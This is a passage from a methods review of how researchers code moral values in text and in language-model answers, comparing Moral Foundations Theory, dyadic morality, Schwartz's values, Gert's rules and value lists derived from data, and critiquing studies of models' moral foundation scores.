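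Dyadic completion is a more serious problem. If people tend to perceive victims in whatever they consider wrong, coders will too. A coder who disapproves of cousin marriage may think of sick children and mark harm as implied, while one who has no objection marks it as absent. A prompted language model could do the same. Coders and models should copy out the words that name the patient or the damage, and mark harm as absent if they can't find any.

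Suppose that of 100 judgments, 40 state harm, 25 imply it, 5 deny it and 30 neither mention nor imply it. A researcher can report that 40 per cent state harm and 65 per cent state or imply it. If coders may imagine victims for the last 30, the second figure could rise to 95 per cent. That would look like strong support for dyadic morality, but the increase would come from the coding rule.

The moral judgment expressed in a text matters as much as the harm it describes. A text can describe with approval a surgeon cutting a patient or a woman injuring an attacker. Because perceived injustice predicts condemnation so strongly, it helps to note whether the text presents the damage as deserved, consented to or unfair.

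Researchers who use these codes to test the theory should have different people rate harm and condemnation, because a single coder's dislike of an act can raise both scores. One group can rate the harm described in a version of the text with the moral verdict removed, while another rates how strongly the original text condemns the act. Researchers can then check whether the two ratings rise together within each foundation, including sanctity.

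The patient and vulnerability fields can distinguish texts that would receive the same care label, such as opposing appeals to care in arguments about abortion. Likewise, an answer about a violent protest might describe frightened demonstrators or outnumbered police officers. The findings of Womick and colleagues suggest that the choice of whom to present as vulnerable is more politically informative than the amount of care language.

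The coding still depends on how explicit the text is. O3-mini's remark that the burglary could harm others names a patient and some damage, so it counts as stated harm. But "others" could mean the householders, the neighbours or future victims, and the remark doesn't suggest that any of them are especially vulnerable. The coder should record "others" and score vulnerability as 0, without picking the most likely group.

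### What the eMFDscore parser can do

The eMFD's scoring program, eMFDscore, can automate part of this work with a parser that looks for agents and targets. The parser works out the grammar of each sentence, including each verb's subject and object, and identifies entities such as people, organizations and countries. It then collects the eMFD words that link an entity to an action, either as the one acting or the one acted upon. Hopp notes that the program can also extract attribute words related to an entity.

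Hopp and colleagues give the example "The United States condemned North Korea for further missile tests". The parser records the United States as the agent of "condemned" and North Korea as its target. The program then averages the eMFD weights and sentiment scores of all the words for which an entity is the agent, and separately of those for which the entity is the target. This shows researchers whether a country appears mostly as the agent or the target of moral or immoral acts.

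These are grammatical roles, and they can be the reverse of the moral ones. In the example, the writer reports that the United States blames North Korea. North Korea is the supposed wrongdoer, its missile tests are the wrong, and the sentence doesn't name anyone they endanger. A coder who treated the parser's output as a harm record would record the United States as harming North Korea. A coder following the procedure above would record North Korea as the agent, the patient as "none" and the harm as absent, and would note that the judgment is the United States' own.

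The same difficulty affects the program's demonstration on news articles about Donald Trump. The most common moral words with Trump as the agent were "promised", "vowed", "threatened" and "pledged". Words with Trump as the target included "voted" and "support" as well as "criticized", "attacked" and "accused". "Attacked" may indicate a victim, but "voted" does not, and "accused" may indicate an alleged culprit. Hopp and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of principle and call for further research on how useful the extraction is.

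The parser probably handles advice from a language model less well than news. News reports name many people and countries, but advice refers to "your brother", "her coworkers" or "you", which a named-entity recognizer may miss. The parser also does not record intention, damage or vulnerability. It is most useful for finding sentences in which a named person or group acts on another, so that coders can read those sentences and assign the moral roles themselves. Coders also need to read a sample of the sentences it skips, because its output will not include unnamed victims.

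## Coding text with general value lists and lists drawn from the text itself

MFT, MAC and dyadic morality are theories of morality, so their categories leave out reasons that fall outside each theory's definition of morality. Advice often depends on such reasons. Suppose a model tells someone to take a job in another city because "you'll learn more there, and you've always wanted to make your own decisions". The answer treats learning and independence as valuable, but it doesn't appeal to a moral foundation, a type of cooperation or a victim. To code it, researchers can use an existing, broader list of values or build one from the texts themselves.

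### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, treats values as the criteria people use to evaluate actions, people and events, which covers much more than right and wrong. The theory has ten values in four groups:

| Value | Aim | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
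| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change |
| Achievement | Success through competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint under social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to us | Self-transcendence |
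| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The values form a circle in which neighbouring values, such as universalism and self-direction, have compatible aims, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. A 2012 refinement divides the circle into 19 values and separates, for example, power over people from power over resources.

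A coder would probably label the job advice self-direction and achievement. If another model advised staying put for a safe pension, the label would be security, and the circle would show that the two answers favor conflicting values. MFT has no comparable account of which foundations conflict.

Coders should still expect to find opposed values in one text. According to i2Insights' *Understanding values*, a short summary of the theory, people pursue competing values through separate acts. But an answer can praise a bold move and warn about savings in the same sentence. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) therefore uses the circle to interpret labels but allows any combination of them.

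Neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had two people choose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The two people agreed on 62.4 per cent, although the researchers had included only texts on which two language models already agreed. When 20 models labelled the same texts, about half of their errors were choosing a value next to the correct one, twice as many as the models' general preferences for certain labels would produce.

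Some of these errors go mostly one way. The models labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. A demand for equal access to hospitals, for example, can be labelled as benevolence. Adding the labels up into the four groups removes this error, because both values belong to self-transcendence. Other errors remain, and conservation still came out three percentage points too low.

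Judging how strongly a text supports a value is harder still. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate texts on each Schwartz value from −10 (strongly opposed) to +10. The models disagreed 48 per cent of the time about whether a text supported or opposed the value. Disagreement fell to 29 per cent when they ranked texts against one another instead.

A good prompt can at least keep the labeller from counting a value just because an answer mentions it. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) asks a model to rate answers on the 19 values based only on what they recommend and the reasoning they give. An answer that names "security" without recommending anything secure should therefore get a low rating.

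The list's broad coverage is a drawback for studying morality, because it mixes moral values with others. Schwartz, in *Universalism values and the inclusiveness of our moral universe*, ran a preliminary study of which values people typically see as moral. Researchers who code text do not always make this distinction. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, say that a sentence has "moral presence" if it expresses any of the 19 values, so a sentence about enjoying a holiday could qualify.

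The extra values also take up part of the total, so a model that gets many questions about careers will have a lower benevolence share. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which values count as moral and calculating shares among those alone.

### Gert's ten rules

Bernard Gert's common morality has the opposite strengths. Its rules forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving someone of freedom or pleasure, deceiving, cheating, breaking promises and breaking the law, and require doing one's duty. Every label is moral, and most are concrete enough that a coder can apply them to an act without a theory of what underlies it. Deception and broken promises each have their own label, whereas an MFT coder has to place them under fairness or loyalty.

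A label identifies the moral rule at stake but not whether the act was right. In one scenario that Chen and colleagues used to test their MoVa prompt, a doctor can save a patient only by removing part of their body, and does so even though the patient doesn't want to be disfigured. Both the annotators and the model chose the label "do not cause pain". A reader could accept that label and still think the operation was right, or think it was wrong mainly because the patient objected.

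The rules describe wrongdoing, so they miss most of what is good beyond avoiding it. Advice to forgive a friend or give to a stranger breaks no rule and need not fulfil a duty, so it can go unlabelled, as the job advice does.

### Sixty values from real dilemmas

A list built from the text starts with the reasons the writers give. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare people with language models. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, with 51,776 human judgments and the reasons for them. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each dilemma to remove the forum's style, and the researchers kept only those it no longer classified as forum posts. Models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a reason each time.

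The researchers built the list of values in four steps:

1. Kaleido, a model trained to name the values at stake in a situation, extracted values from every human and model rationale. This gave 3,783 different expressions, many of them nearly identical, such as "emotional well-being of Michael" and "emotional well-being of your brother".
2. An algorithm grouped expressions with similar embeddings into 73 clusters. The clusters were poor, with a silhouette score of 0.09. This score runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the clusters overlap.
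3. GPT-4o-mini named the clusters, removed redundant ones and moved expressions that seemed misplaced.
4. Five research assistants merged and corrected the result. Four of them arrived at the same 60 values.

The low silhouette score means that the data did not separate cleanly into groups, and GPT-4o-mini and the assistants did much of the sorting that produced the 60 values. The assistants started from the model's version, so their agreement is not independent support for the list. The list also keeps some closely related values separate, such as care, compassion and nurturing, or welfare and well-being. The published version has 59 entries and omits honesty, one of the ten most common values, so other researchers cannot reuse the full list.

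Russo and colleagues measured concentration in two ways. The simpler measure is the share of all value mentions that go to the ten most common values. It was 81.6 per cent for models and 35.2 per cent for people, although nine of the ten values were the same. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. The other measure is normalized entropy, which they calculated for each dilemma:

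normalized entropy = −(sum of *p* × log *p*) ÷ log *K*

Here *p* is a value's share of the mentions and *K* is the number of values. The result is 0 if every mention is of the same value and 1 if all values are mentioned equally often. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. If *K* is 60, an even spread over about ten values would score 0.57, and an even spread over between six and seven would score 0.46.

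The gap between people and models within a single dilemma is therefore much smaller than it appears from the top-ten shares, probably because people bring up different values in different dilemmas while models keep using the same few.

Models do seem to draw on a narrower set of values than people, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The human reasons came from many people, and one person commenting on a thousand dilemmas might also favour certain values. People had read the detailed original posts, while the models read rewritten versions and had instructions to be impartial and concise. Kaleido's categories also overlap. If people's varied wording leads it to extract "care", "compassion" and "nurturing" where a model's standard phrasing always yields "care", people will look more diverse without having more values.

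The longer list captures information that MFT's categories lose. Russo and colleagues gave models value profiles based on how often people used each of the 60 values for a given topic. The profiles reduced the average difference between how often models and people judged the behaviour acceptable from 22 percentage points to 8. Profiles based on moral foundations brought no improvement. Any 60 categories can describe a topic more closely than six, so this is better evidence for a detailed list than for this particular one.

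### Values in real conversations

Dilemmas are only a small part of what people bring to a chatbot. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built a list of values from ordinary use. They sampled 700,000 conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described the values the assistant showed in each conversation, using one to four words per value, which produced 3,307 different values.

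The researchers grouped them into a hierarchy. At each level, an algorithm put values with similar embeddings together, and a smaller Claude model proposed broader categories, assigned the values to them and renamed each category to fit its contents. A formula set how quickly the list shrank:

clusters at one level ÷ clusters at the level below = (top-level clusters ÷ starting values)^(1 ÷ (levels − 1))

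The researchers decided in advance to have five top-level clusters, so that number is not a finding about Claude. Going from 3,307 values to five clusters in a four-level hierarchy means that each level should have about one-ninth as many items as the level below. The three levels above the values ended up with 266, 26 and 5 clusters.

The five top-level categories were practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values together made up over half of all mentions. The most common values were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Huang and colleagues found an equivalent for each of Schwartz's values, but the lists made for people contained few epistemic values. Rarer values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship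 advice, and "harm prevention" was typical of replies that resisted what the user wanted.

Helpfulness probably ranks first partly because the labeller was prompted to look for places where the assistant "helps the user achieve" their values. In one published example, a user asks for a shorter product title and the assistant supplies it. The labeller found helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. With a stricter prompt, which asked only for values the assistant had stated, it found none. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's answers.

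When a model writes a prayer at a user's request, the text expresses religious devotion, but that value is probably not the model's own.

Six reviewers checked 80 conversations and accepted the extracted values 98.8 per cent of the time. The reviewers judged values that had already been extracted, which is an easier test than comparing those values with labels that people had assigned independently. Huang and colleagues did not measure agreement among the reviewers. The study's figures for users and Claude are not comparable, because the labeller counted both stated and implied values for Claude but only explicitly stated values for users.

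### Grouping values that vary together

Clustering by embedding groups values whose names have similar meanings, while psycho-lexical research groups values that the same people tend to hold. Psychologists who do this research assume that a language has words for the important differences between people, so they collect such words from dictionaries, have people rate themselves on each, and look for ratings that correlate.

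In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted this to machine text. Their system extracted value-laden statements from model outputs, named the values behind them and dropped near-duplicates. They then combined 33 models with 21 prompts that steered them towards particular values, and scored the resulting 693 "subjects" on each value. A principal component analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that capture most of the variation, gave five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Equity and teamwork mean different things, but both belong to social responsibility because subjects that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

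The five factors had a comparative fit index of 0.68, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four groups and 0.23 for the ten values. A value of 0.68 is still a poor fit, and the new system did slightly worse than Schwartz's on the RMSEA. The comparison also favoured the new system because the researchers had built it from half of the same data, after removing values that did not fit clearly. The risk-taking factor may partly describe the steering prompts, since a prompt that makes a model adventurous will raise boldness and thrill-seeking together.

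### Choosing between a borrowed list and a new one

A list drawn from the text is useful mainly because it can include values that a theory left out. Moral theories would not have led researchers to count transparency or professionalism, and a coder using MFT would have missed both in tens of thousands of conversations. But other researchers could group the values differently.

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, applied Anthropic's clustering method to 5,728 Reddit dilemmas. They extracted 2,288 values and grouped them into four top-level categories: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. Three models favoured growth over benevolence when the two conflicted. The categories closely match Schwartz's four groups, which the researchers take as a sign of theoretical coherence. But the match is weak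 support for Schwartz's theory, because the researchers chose the number of categories and GPT-4o, which named the clusters, was almost certainly trained on text about the theory. The names include Schwartz's own terms "security", "achievement" and "benevolence".

A new list also prevents comparison with earlier research on people. Psychologists have measured Schwartz's values in many countries, so a model's benevolence score can be compared with people's scores. No such surveys exist for "professionalism" as Claude's labeller applied the term. Chen and colleagues left lists derived from model text out of the MoVa collection to reduce bias, but others now use such lists as ready-made schemes. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) turns the 266 clusters from Claude's conversations into a fixed set of definitions, so studies of other models then use categories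 based on how one company's assistant behaves.

Researchers can get some of both advantages by labelling each item twice. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) gives each of 140 moral statements one Schwartz value and adds labels from MFT and MAC, so readers can translate results between schemes. Researchers with a new list could add such labels to a sample of answers. They should also repeat the grouping with a different model and a different number of top-level categories. If models still favour growth over benevolence when another model groups the values, the finding does not depend on GPT-4o's grouping.

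## Drawing conclusions about a model from foundation scores

Researchers have used MFT to conclude that models can imitate liberals and conservatives, and that models take disloyalty less seriously than Americans do. Others have concluded that the foundations exist as separate directions inside the models. How well supported each conclusion is depends mostly on what the researchers asked and what they compared the answers with.

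### Imitating liberals and conservatives

Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, was the first to test whether models reproduce the moral vocabulary that MFT attributes to political groups. Each of the 12,000 prompts combined one of 3,000 scenarios with a political identity and a verdict, so the model had to explain, as a liberal or a conservative, why an act was moral or immoral. Meta's OPT-30B and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models answered each prompt once, in up to about 50 words.

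Simmons scored the answers with the MFD, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD and converted the scores to shares. The effect of identity for a given scenario and verdict was:

effect = foundation's share in the liberal answer − its share in the conservative answer

MFT predicts positive effects for care and fairness and negative effects for loyalty, authority and sanctity. Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries give 60 average effects. Of these, 49 went in the predicted direction. The other 11 went the opposite way, each by less than one percentage point.

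The comparison is a good one because both answers concern the same scenario and defend the same verdict, so much of the dictionaries' bias cancels out. The three lists also share few words, so a few odd entries are unlikely to have produced the result. But the 60 effects are not independent, because all three dictionaries scored the same answers, and because shares add up to one, which makes the five effects for any model and dictionary add up to zero.

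The prompts also specified the verdict, so the answers don't show which verdict the models would have given otherwise. They show that the models could write the kind of justification MFT expects from a liberal or a conservative. Real liberals and conservatives don't always write that way. In the congressional tweets that Wang and Inbar analysed, Democrats used more language related to all five foundations than Republicans did.

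These models are several generations old, and the result is mainly of historical interest. Later researchers have mostly asked models for ratings instead of counting their words, and also looked at how models answer without an assigned identity.

### Rating moral violations

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short scenarios from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The scenarios come from the Moral Foundations Vignettes (Clifford et al., 2015). Each is meant to violate one foundation or, for comparison, only a social norm. In one loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenarios.

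The models ranked violations of the foundations in roughly the same order as the Americans did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty. Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the American average than its smaller or earlier ones.

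This conclusion depends on the human ratings. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave 90 of the vignettes to six chatbots and found that all six rated care and fairness violations 0.53 to 0.93 points worse than binding ones. They infer that the models give more weight to the individualizing foundations. But they didn't compare the ratings with people's, so the gap may only mean that the acts of cruelty and cheating in the vignettes are worse than the acts of disloyalty.

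Even when human ratings are available for comparison, a model may use the scale differently from people. Suppose people rate cruelty at 3 on average and disloyalty at 1.5. A model with the same priorities but a habit of giving more extreme ratings might answer 3.5 and 1, and so appear to overvalue care and undervalue loyalty. To rule this out, a researcher can plot the model's rating of each scenario against the human rating and check whether the loyalty scenarios fall below the general trend.

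Kirgis also calculated the ratings in two ways. For most models, the score was the average of ten answers. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, it was the sum of the three most likely ratings, each multiplied by its probability. The published formula does not rescale those probabilities to add up to one. If a model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to a rating of 3, 25 per cent to 2 and 10 per cent to 4, the formula gives 2.7 instead of 2.84. The error is small, but because it affects only two companies' models, it could distort comparisons with the others.

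The low loyalty ratings may reflect a concern for honesty rather than a low regard for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty in these scenarios, and that companies train their models to value honesty. For instance, the employee's joke may accurately describe a bad year. Scenarios in which someone betrays a group by lying would help separate the two explanations.

Oliver and colleagues repeated their vignettes five times and measured the stability of the ratings with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every repetition gives identical ratings. The correlation ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. For loyalty alone, Gemini's was only 0.05, so either its ratings changed a great deal between repetitions or it rated all the loyalty scenarios much the same. The high figures show that a model gives similar ratings when it gets the same prompt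 again, but not that it would do so if the wording changed.

### Questionnaires and the wording of the prompt

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, varied the prompt. They gave four models statements from the 2009 study of liberals and conservatives, such as "Loyalty to one's group is more important than individual concerns", and asked how strongly the models agreed. Some prompts gave only instructions for answering, some told the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative, and some described a fictional person. The table gives the size of the gap between the models' average answers and those of real liberals or conservatives, on a six-point scale:

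| Foundation | No identity, vs liberals | No identity, vs conservatives | "Liberal", vs liberals | "Conservative", vs conservatives | Conservative persona, vs conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.38 |
| Sanctity | 1.70 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 1.38 |

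Without an assigned identity, the models matched neither real liberals nor real conservatives. They came fairly close to liberals when told to answer as liberals, but were much less accurate as conservatives. Their answers without an identity differed significantly from their "conservative" answers only on fairness. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' basic outlook resembles the way the models represent conservatism.

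A simpler explanation is that the models tend to agree with any statement, a possibility Smith-Vaniz and colleagues acknowledge. Without an identity, the models broadly agreed more strongly than people did with statements about every foundation. Under MFT, conservatives are the ones who endorse all five foundations, so a respondent that tends to agree with anything will look conservative. Presenting models with opposite statements would test this explanation. If a model agrees that soldiers should obey orders they disagree with, and also that they should refuse such orders, its agreement with the first statement does not show respect for authority.

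This tendency could also help explain why researchers disagree about models' politics. In a 2023 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, GPT-3's answers to the MFQ resembled those of conservatives, whereas the models Kirgis tested looked liberal. The two studies used different models and different instruments. A habit of agreeing would raise every foundation score on a questionnaire, but it can't explain why models rated disloyalty as less wrong than people did.

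Mismatched answer scales can also distort comparisons between models and people. In the final prompt that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues published, the answers run from 0 to 5, while the human answers run from 1 to 6. A researcher who forgot to convert one scale to the other would shift every score by one point, which is more than most of the gaps in the table.

The personas produced the most exaggerated answers. Models playing conservative characters endorsed authority and sanctity far more strongly than real conservatives had. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, but the characters were themselves stereotypes, and not always apt ones. They were supposed to reflect American demographics, yet one of the "highly representative" liberals lives in Singapore and another in Vancouver. The result is evidence of how models play such characters, and it may not predict how they answer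 a real user whose age, job and religion they know.

A model's questionnaire answers may also conflict with its judgments of particular cases. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the MFQ and 68 of the vignettes. Each model was reasonably consistent within each instrument, but the values it endorsed on the questionnaire conflicted with its judgments of the vignettes. People's answers to the two instruments tend to agree. Nunes and colleagues call the conflict hypocrisy and compare the models to a person who considers unfairness highly relevant to morality but sees nothing wrong with copying in an exam.

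They concede that "deception" probably doesn't describe what happens in a language model well. "Hypocrisy" also implies that the model professes values in its questionnaire answers. If the MFQ answers partly reflect a habit of agreeing, the conflict shows only that the two instruments measure different things. Jung and colleagues found a similar mismatch between questionnaire scores and advice, so a researcher who wants to know how much weight a model gives to loyalty in its advice should code that advice.

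### The choice of human baseline

The human samples date from 2009 and from 2015 or earlier, so a gap between a 2025 model and either sample could come partly from changes in American opinion. Kirgis used the later sample's vignette ratings. The 2009 study recruited 2,212 volunteers with a median age of 32, including more than twice as many liberals (1,174) as conservatives (500).

A national average also hides political differences. Suppose conservatives rate a set of loyalty violations at 2.4 and liberals at 1.8, and the two groups are equally large. A model that answers 1.8 is 0.3 points below the average but matches liberals exactly. If a newer version answers 1.7, it has moved further from the human average but is still close to liberals. Kirgis recommends combining several human samples, which would help most if researchers also reported the results separately by group.

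It also helps to compare a model's distance from the human average with that of individual people. Simmons did this using scenarios for which several people had each written reasons in their own words. He took the average of their foundation shares for each scenario as the human consensus. GPT-3.5's shares generally differed from the consensus more than individual people's did. This is better evidence that a model is unusual than a gap from the average alone, because most people differ from the average too.

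*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites Zewail and colleagues (2026), among others, for the view that training mostly on English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated societies. Researchers who use the MFQ-2 to measure this skew should treat purity scores with caution, because Atari and colleagues found them hard to compare between countries.

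### Topics that supply the vocabulary

A model's foundation scores also depend on what people ask it about. Simmons selected scenarios that clearly involved a single foundation and found, for all five foundations, that GPT-3.5 used more words from that foundation than it did on average. This is reassuring about the dictionaries, because their scores respond to content, but it also means that scores from ordinary conversations partly reflect what users ask. If one chatbot gets mostly questions about ageing parents and another mostly questions about contracts, their care and fairness scores will differ even if both would answer any given question identically.

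Using the same prompts for every model solves most of this problem, although answers will still repeat words from the prompt. Researchers can rescore the answers without those words and see whether the difference between the models remains.

The explanations that Oliver and colleagues collected illustrate a related difficulty. Each chatbot gave a one-sentence reason for every rating, for a total of 2,700 sentences. In 56.7 per cent of them, the foundation with the highest eMFD score was the one the vignette was designed to violate. That seems low, given that an explanation about copying in an exam almost has to mention cheating. But some of the mismatched labels may be correct. If a model condemns a sanctity violation because it endangers someone's health, care is the right label for the explanation.

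Oliver and colleagues report 88.1 per cent accuracy for a method that combines a keyword list with a trained classifier. They kept the keyword label wherever it matched the intended foundation, so 1,903 sentences counted as correct automatically. They then trained the classifier on those sentences. To reach 88.1 per cent overall, the classifier had to label only about 60 per cent of the other 797 correctly. The method also can't be used on ordinary answers, because they have no intended foundation to check against.

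Their figures for individual foundations are also inconsistent. They report that the method identified 93 per cent of the sanctity explanations overall, but between 22 and 40 per cent for each chatbot. An overall rate can't be higher than the rate for every chatbot, so the two sets of figures must measure different things. Until we know what each set measures, the lower figures are not good evidence that models avoid the language of sanctity.

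In *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) kept the topic constant by comparing texts with their edited versions. They asked 12 open models to revise, rewrite or continue 20,980 texts from social media and the news, without mentioning morality in the prompts. A classifier scored each foundation from 0 to 1 before and after the edit.

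They measured changes in strength with a formula that gives extra weight to scores that cross 0.5:

adjusted score = score + 0.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))

The strength measure is the average change in the five adjusted scores. A foundation that rises from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 0.78 to the total change, so if two foundations do this and the other three stay the same, the average is 0.31. A second measure is the share of the ten possible pairs of foundations whose order has changed.

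Revising and rewriting barely changed the strength of the moral content (−0.03 to 0.05), but 8 to 25 per cent of the pairs changed order. Continuing a text raised the strength by 0.22 to 0.45. When the models continued texts that had no moral content, they tended to add some, mostly about authority and loyalty.

The changes in order may mean little. If a text scores 0.9 for care and close to zero for everything else, a trivial edit can swap two of the lowest scores. Greco and colleagues also used only texts for which the classifier had matched the human labels perfectly, about one in eight of the moral texts. Rewriting such a text may make the classifier less accurate without changing the moral content. The increase in continued texts is too large to dismiss for these reasons. But people might add as much if they continued the same tweets, and the study has no human editors for comparison.

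In a further experiment that gives clearer evidence about the models, Greco and colleagues told them to emphasize any moral content they found in a text and to return the text unchanged if it had none. The models often added moral language to neutral texts anyway. A user who asks a model to emphasize the moral content of a draft may therefore get back an argument that was not in the draft.

### Evidence from inside models

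All the evidence so far comes from what models write, but researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Yu and colleagues did this with seven base models, which have only learned to predict text, and a version of each that developers had further trained to follow instructions. For each foundation, they used more than 200 short scenarios, recorded the activations at the end of each, and subtracted the average for scenarios that broke only a social convention. This gave them a direction in the space of activations for each foundation. If the loyalty direction does represent loyalty, Reddit comments that people labelled as loyalty should lie further along it than non-moral comments.

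This was true of all five foundations in all seven base models, so the distinctions do not depend on later training by developers. That training changed the distinctions in different ways, for example strengthening the care direction in the smaller Llama model and weakening all five directions in the smallest Qwen model.

The foundations were only modestly separable, though Yu and colleagues describe them as "highly separable". In the base models, the median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, measured at the layer of each model where the separation was greatest. Guessing gives 0.5. Mformer, which was trained on similar comments, reached 0.84, so the activations may well contain more information about the foundations than a single direction captures.

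Adding a direction to a model's activations also changed its answers to the MFQ-2. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the change was almost proportional to the amount added. This is evidence that the directions can affect what a model writes, which reading activations alone can't establish. But the effect was on questionnaire answers, which are a poor predictor of the advice a model gives. A stronger test would be to add the loyalty direction while the model answers dilemmas about friends and employers, and check whether its recommendations change.

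Yu and colleagues argue that separate directions support theories with several foundations over theories that reduce morality to harm. That doesn't follow, because a model could separate the scenarios by subject matter even if people condemned all of them for perceived harm. A fairer test would compare scenarios that differ in foundation but not in setting or perceived harm.

Neither this study nor *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* found the individualizing and binding groups that MFT predicts. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues examined, including six of the seven base models. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14, as the theory predicts, but sanctity stood apart from both in 12.

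*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* covers three models from the OLMo family. Its significance test was too weak to settle whether they follow MFT's grouping, but of the ten possible divisions, MFT's never ranked higher than third for fit at any layer of any model. This is mild evidence against the grouping, though it doesn't rule out a weak version of it.

The two studies disagree about how close care and sanctity are to other foundations. In the smallest OLMo model, care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, whereas Yu and colleagues found each of them relatively isolated. The studies used different models and methods. The OLMo study paired each moral sentence with a neutral one on the same topic and averaged the activations over the whole sentence. Either choice could change which foundations appear close together.

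The directions may depend heavily on the texts used to find them. The OLMo study calculated directions from 240 pairs of sentences written by a language model, and again from 30 of the published vignettes. The cosine between the two directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty, where 1 means identical. Directions for different foundations from the same set of sentences had an average cosine of about 0.41. The care direction from one set of texts was therefore more like the other foundations' directions from that set than like the care direction from the other set.

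This is partly because all the directions within a set were measured against the same neutral texts, which makes them more alike. The vignettes also included only five examples per foundation, so those directions are imprecise. With several large, independent sets of texts, researchers could check whether the directions for loyalty resemble one another more than they resemble those for care or authority.

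## Testing whether a conclusion survives a change of scheme

A conclusion from labelled answers can depend on the instrument or on the coding scheme, and it matters which of the two is responsible.

If a researcher keeps MFT's categories but replaces a word list with a classifier, both instruments should measure the same five foundations. If the result changes, at least one of them is measuring something else. If the researcher replaces MFT with MAC, the results can differ even when both sets of labels are correct, because "loyalty" and "family" are different categories.

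It helps to make one change at a time. Replacing the eMFD with the eMACD, for example, changes both the categories and the annotations.

### Another instrument for the same categories

A finding can change with the instrument used to measure it. In Reddit posts about family and marriage, four foundations were prominent with MFD 2.0, but only loyalty was prominent with Mformer. The posts came from a 2022 study in which a team led by Nguyen sorted over 100,000 discussions into topics. The team used MFD 2.0 to find the share of posts that contained each foundation, and the share of verdicts, which were the highest-rated judgments from other users.

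When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, the results for verdicts on family and marriage posts changed too. Care was prominent with both instruments, but the other major concern was sanctity with MFD 2.0 and loyalty with Mformer. The results also differed for most of the 47 topics in the original study.

Part of this may come from the family words in MFD 2.0, such as "wife" under loyalty, which are counted even when no one is making a moral claim. Mformer agrees much better with human labels, so its results deserve more weight where the two disagree. The conclusions that both instruments support are that loyalty is prominent in the posts and care is prominent in the verdicts. The agreement on loyalty is weaker evidence than it seems, because MFD 2.0's result may come from counting the word "wife".

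A multiverse analysis extends this kind of check by repeating one study under many reasonable combinations of choices. In *A multiverse analysis of moral rhetoric in multilingual textual corpora*, Hopp, Bos and Sheets Thibaut proposed one for party manifestos that would vary the dictionary, the scoring technique and the translation. In *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, Stecker and Hopp (2025) carried out a similar plan on 810 manifestos from 29 countries. They argue that researchers have accumulated many unstandardised tools and seldom explain why they chose one over another.

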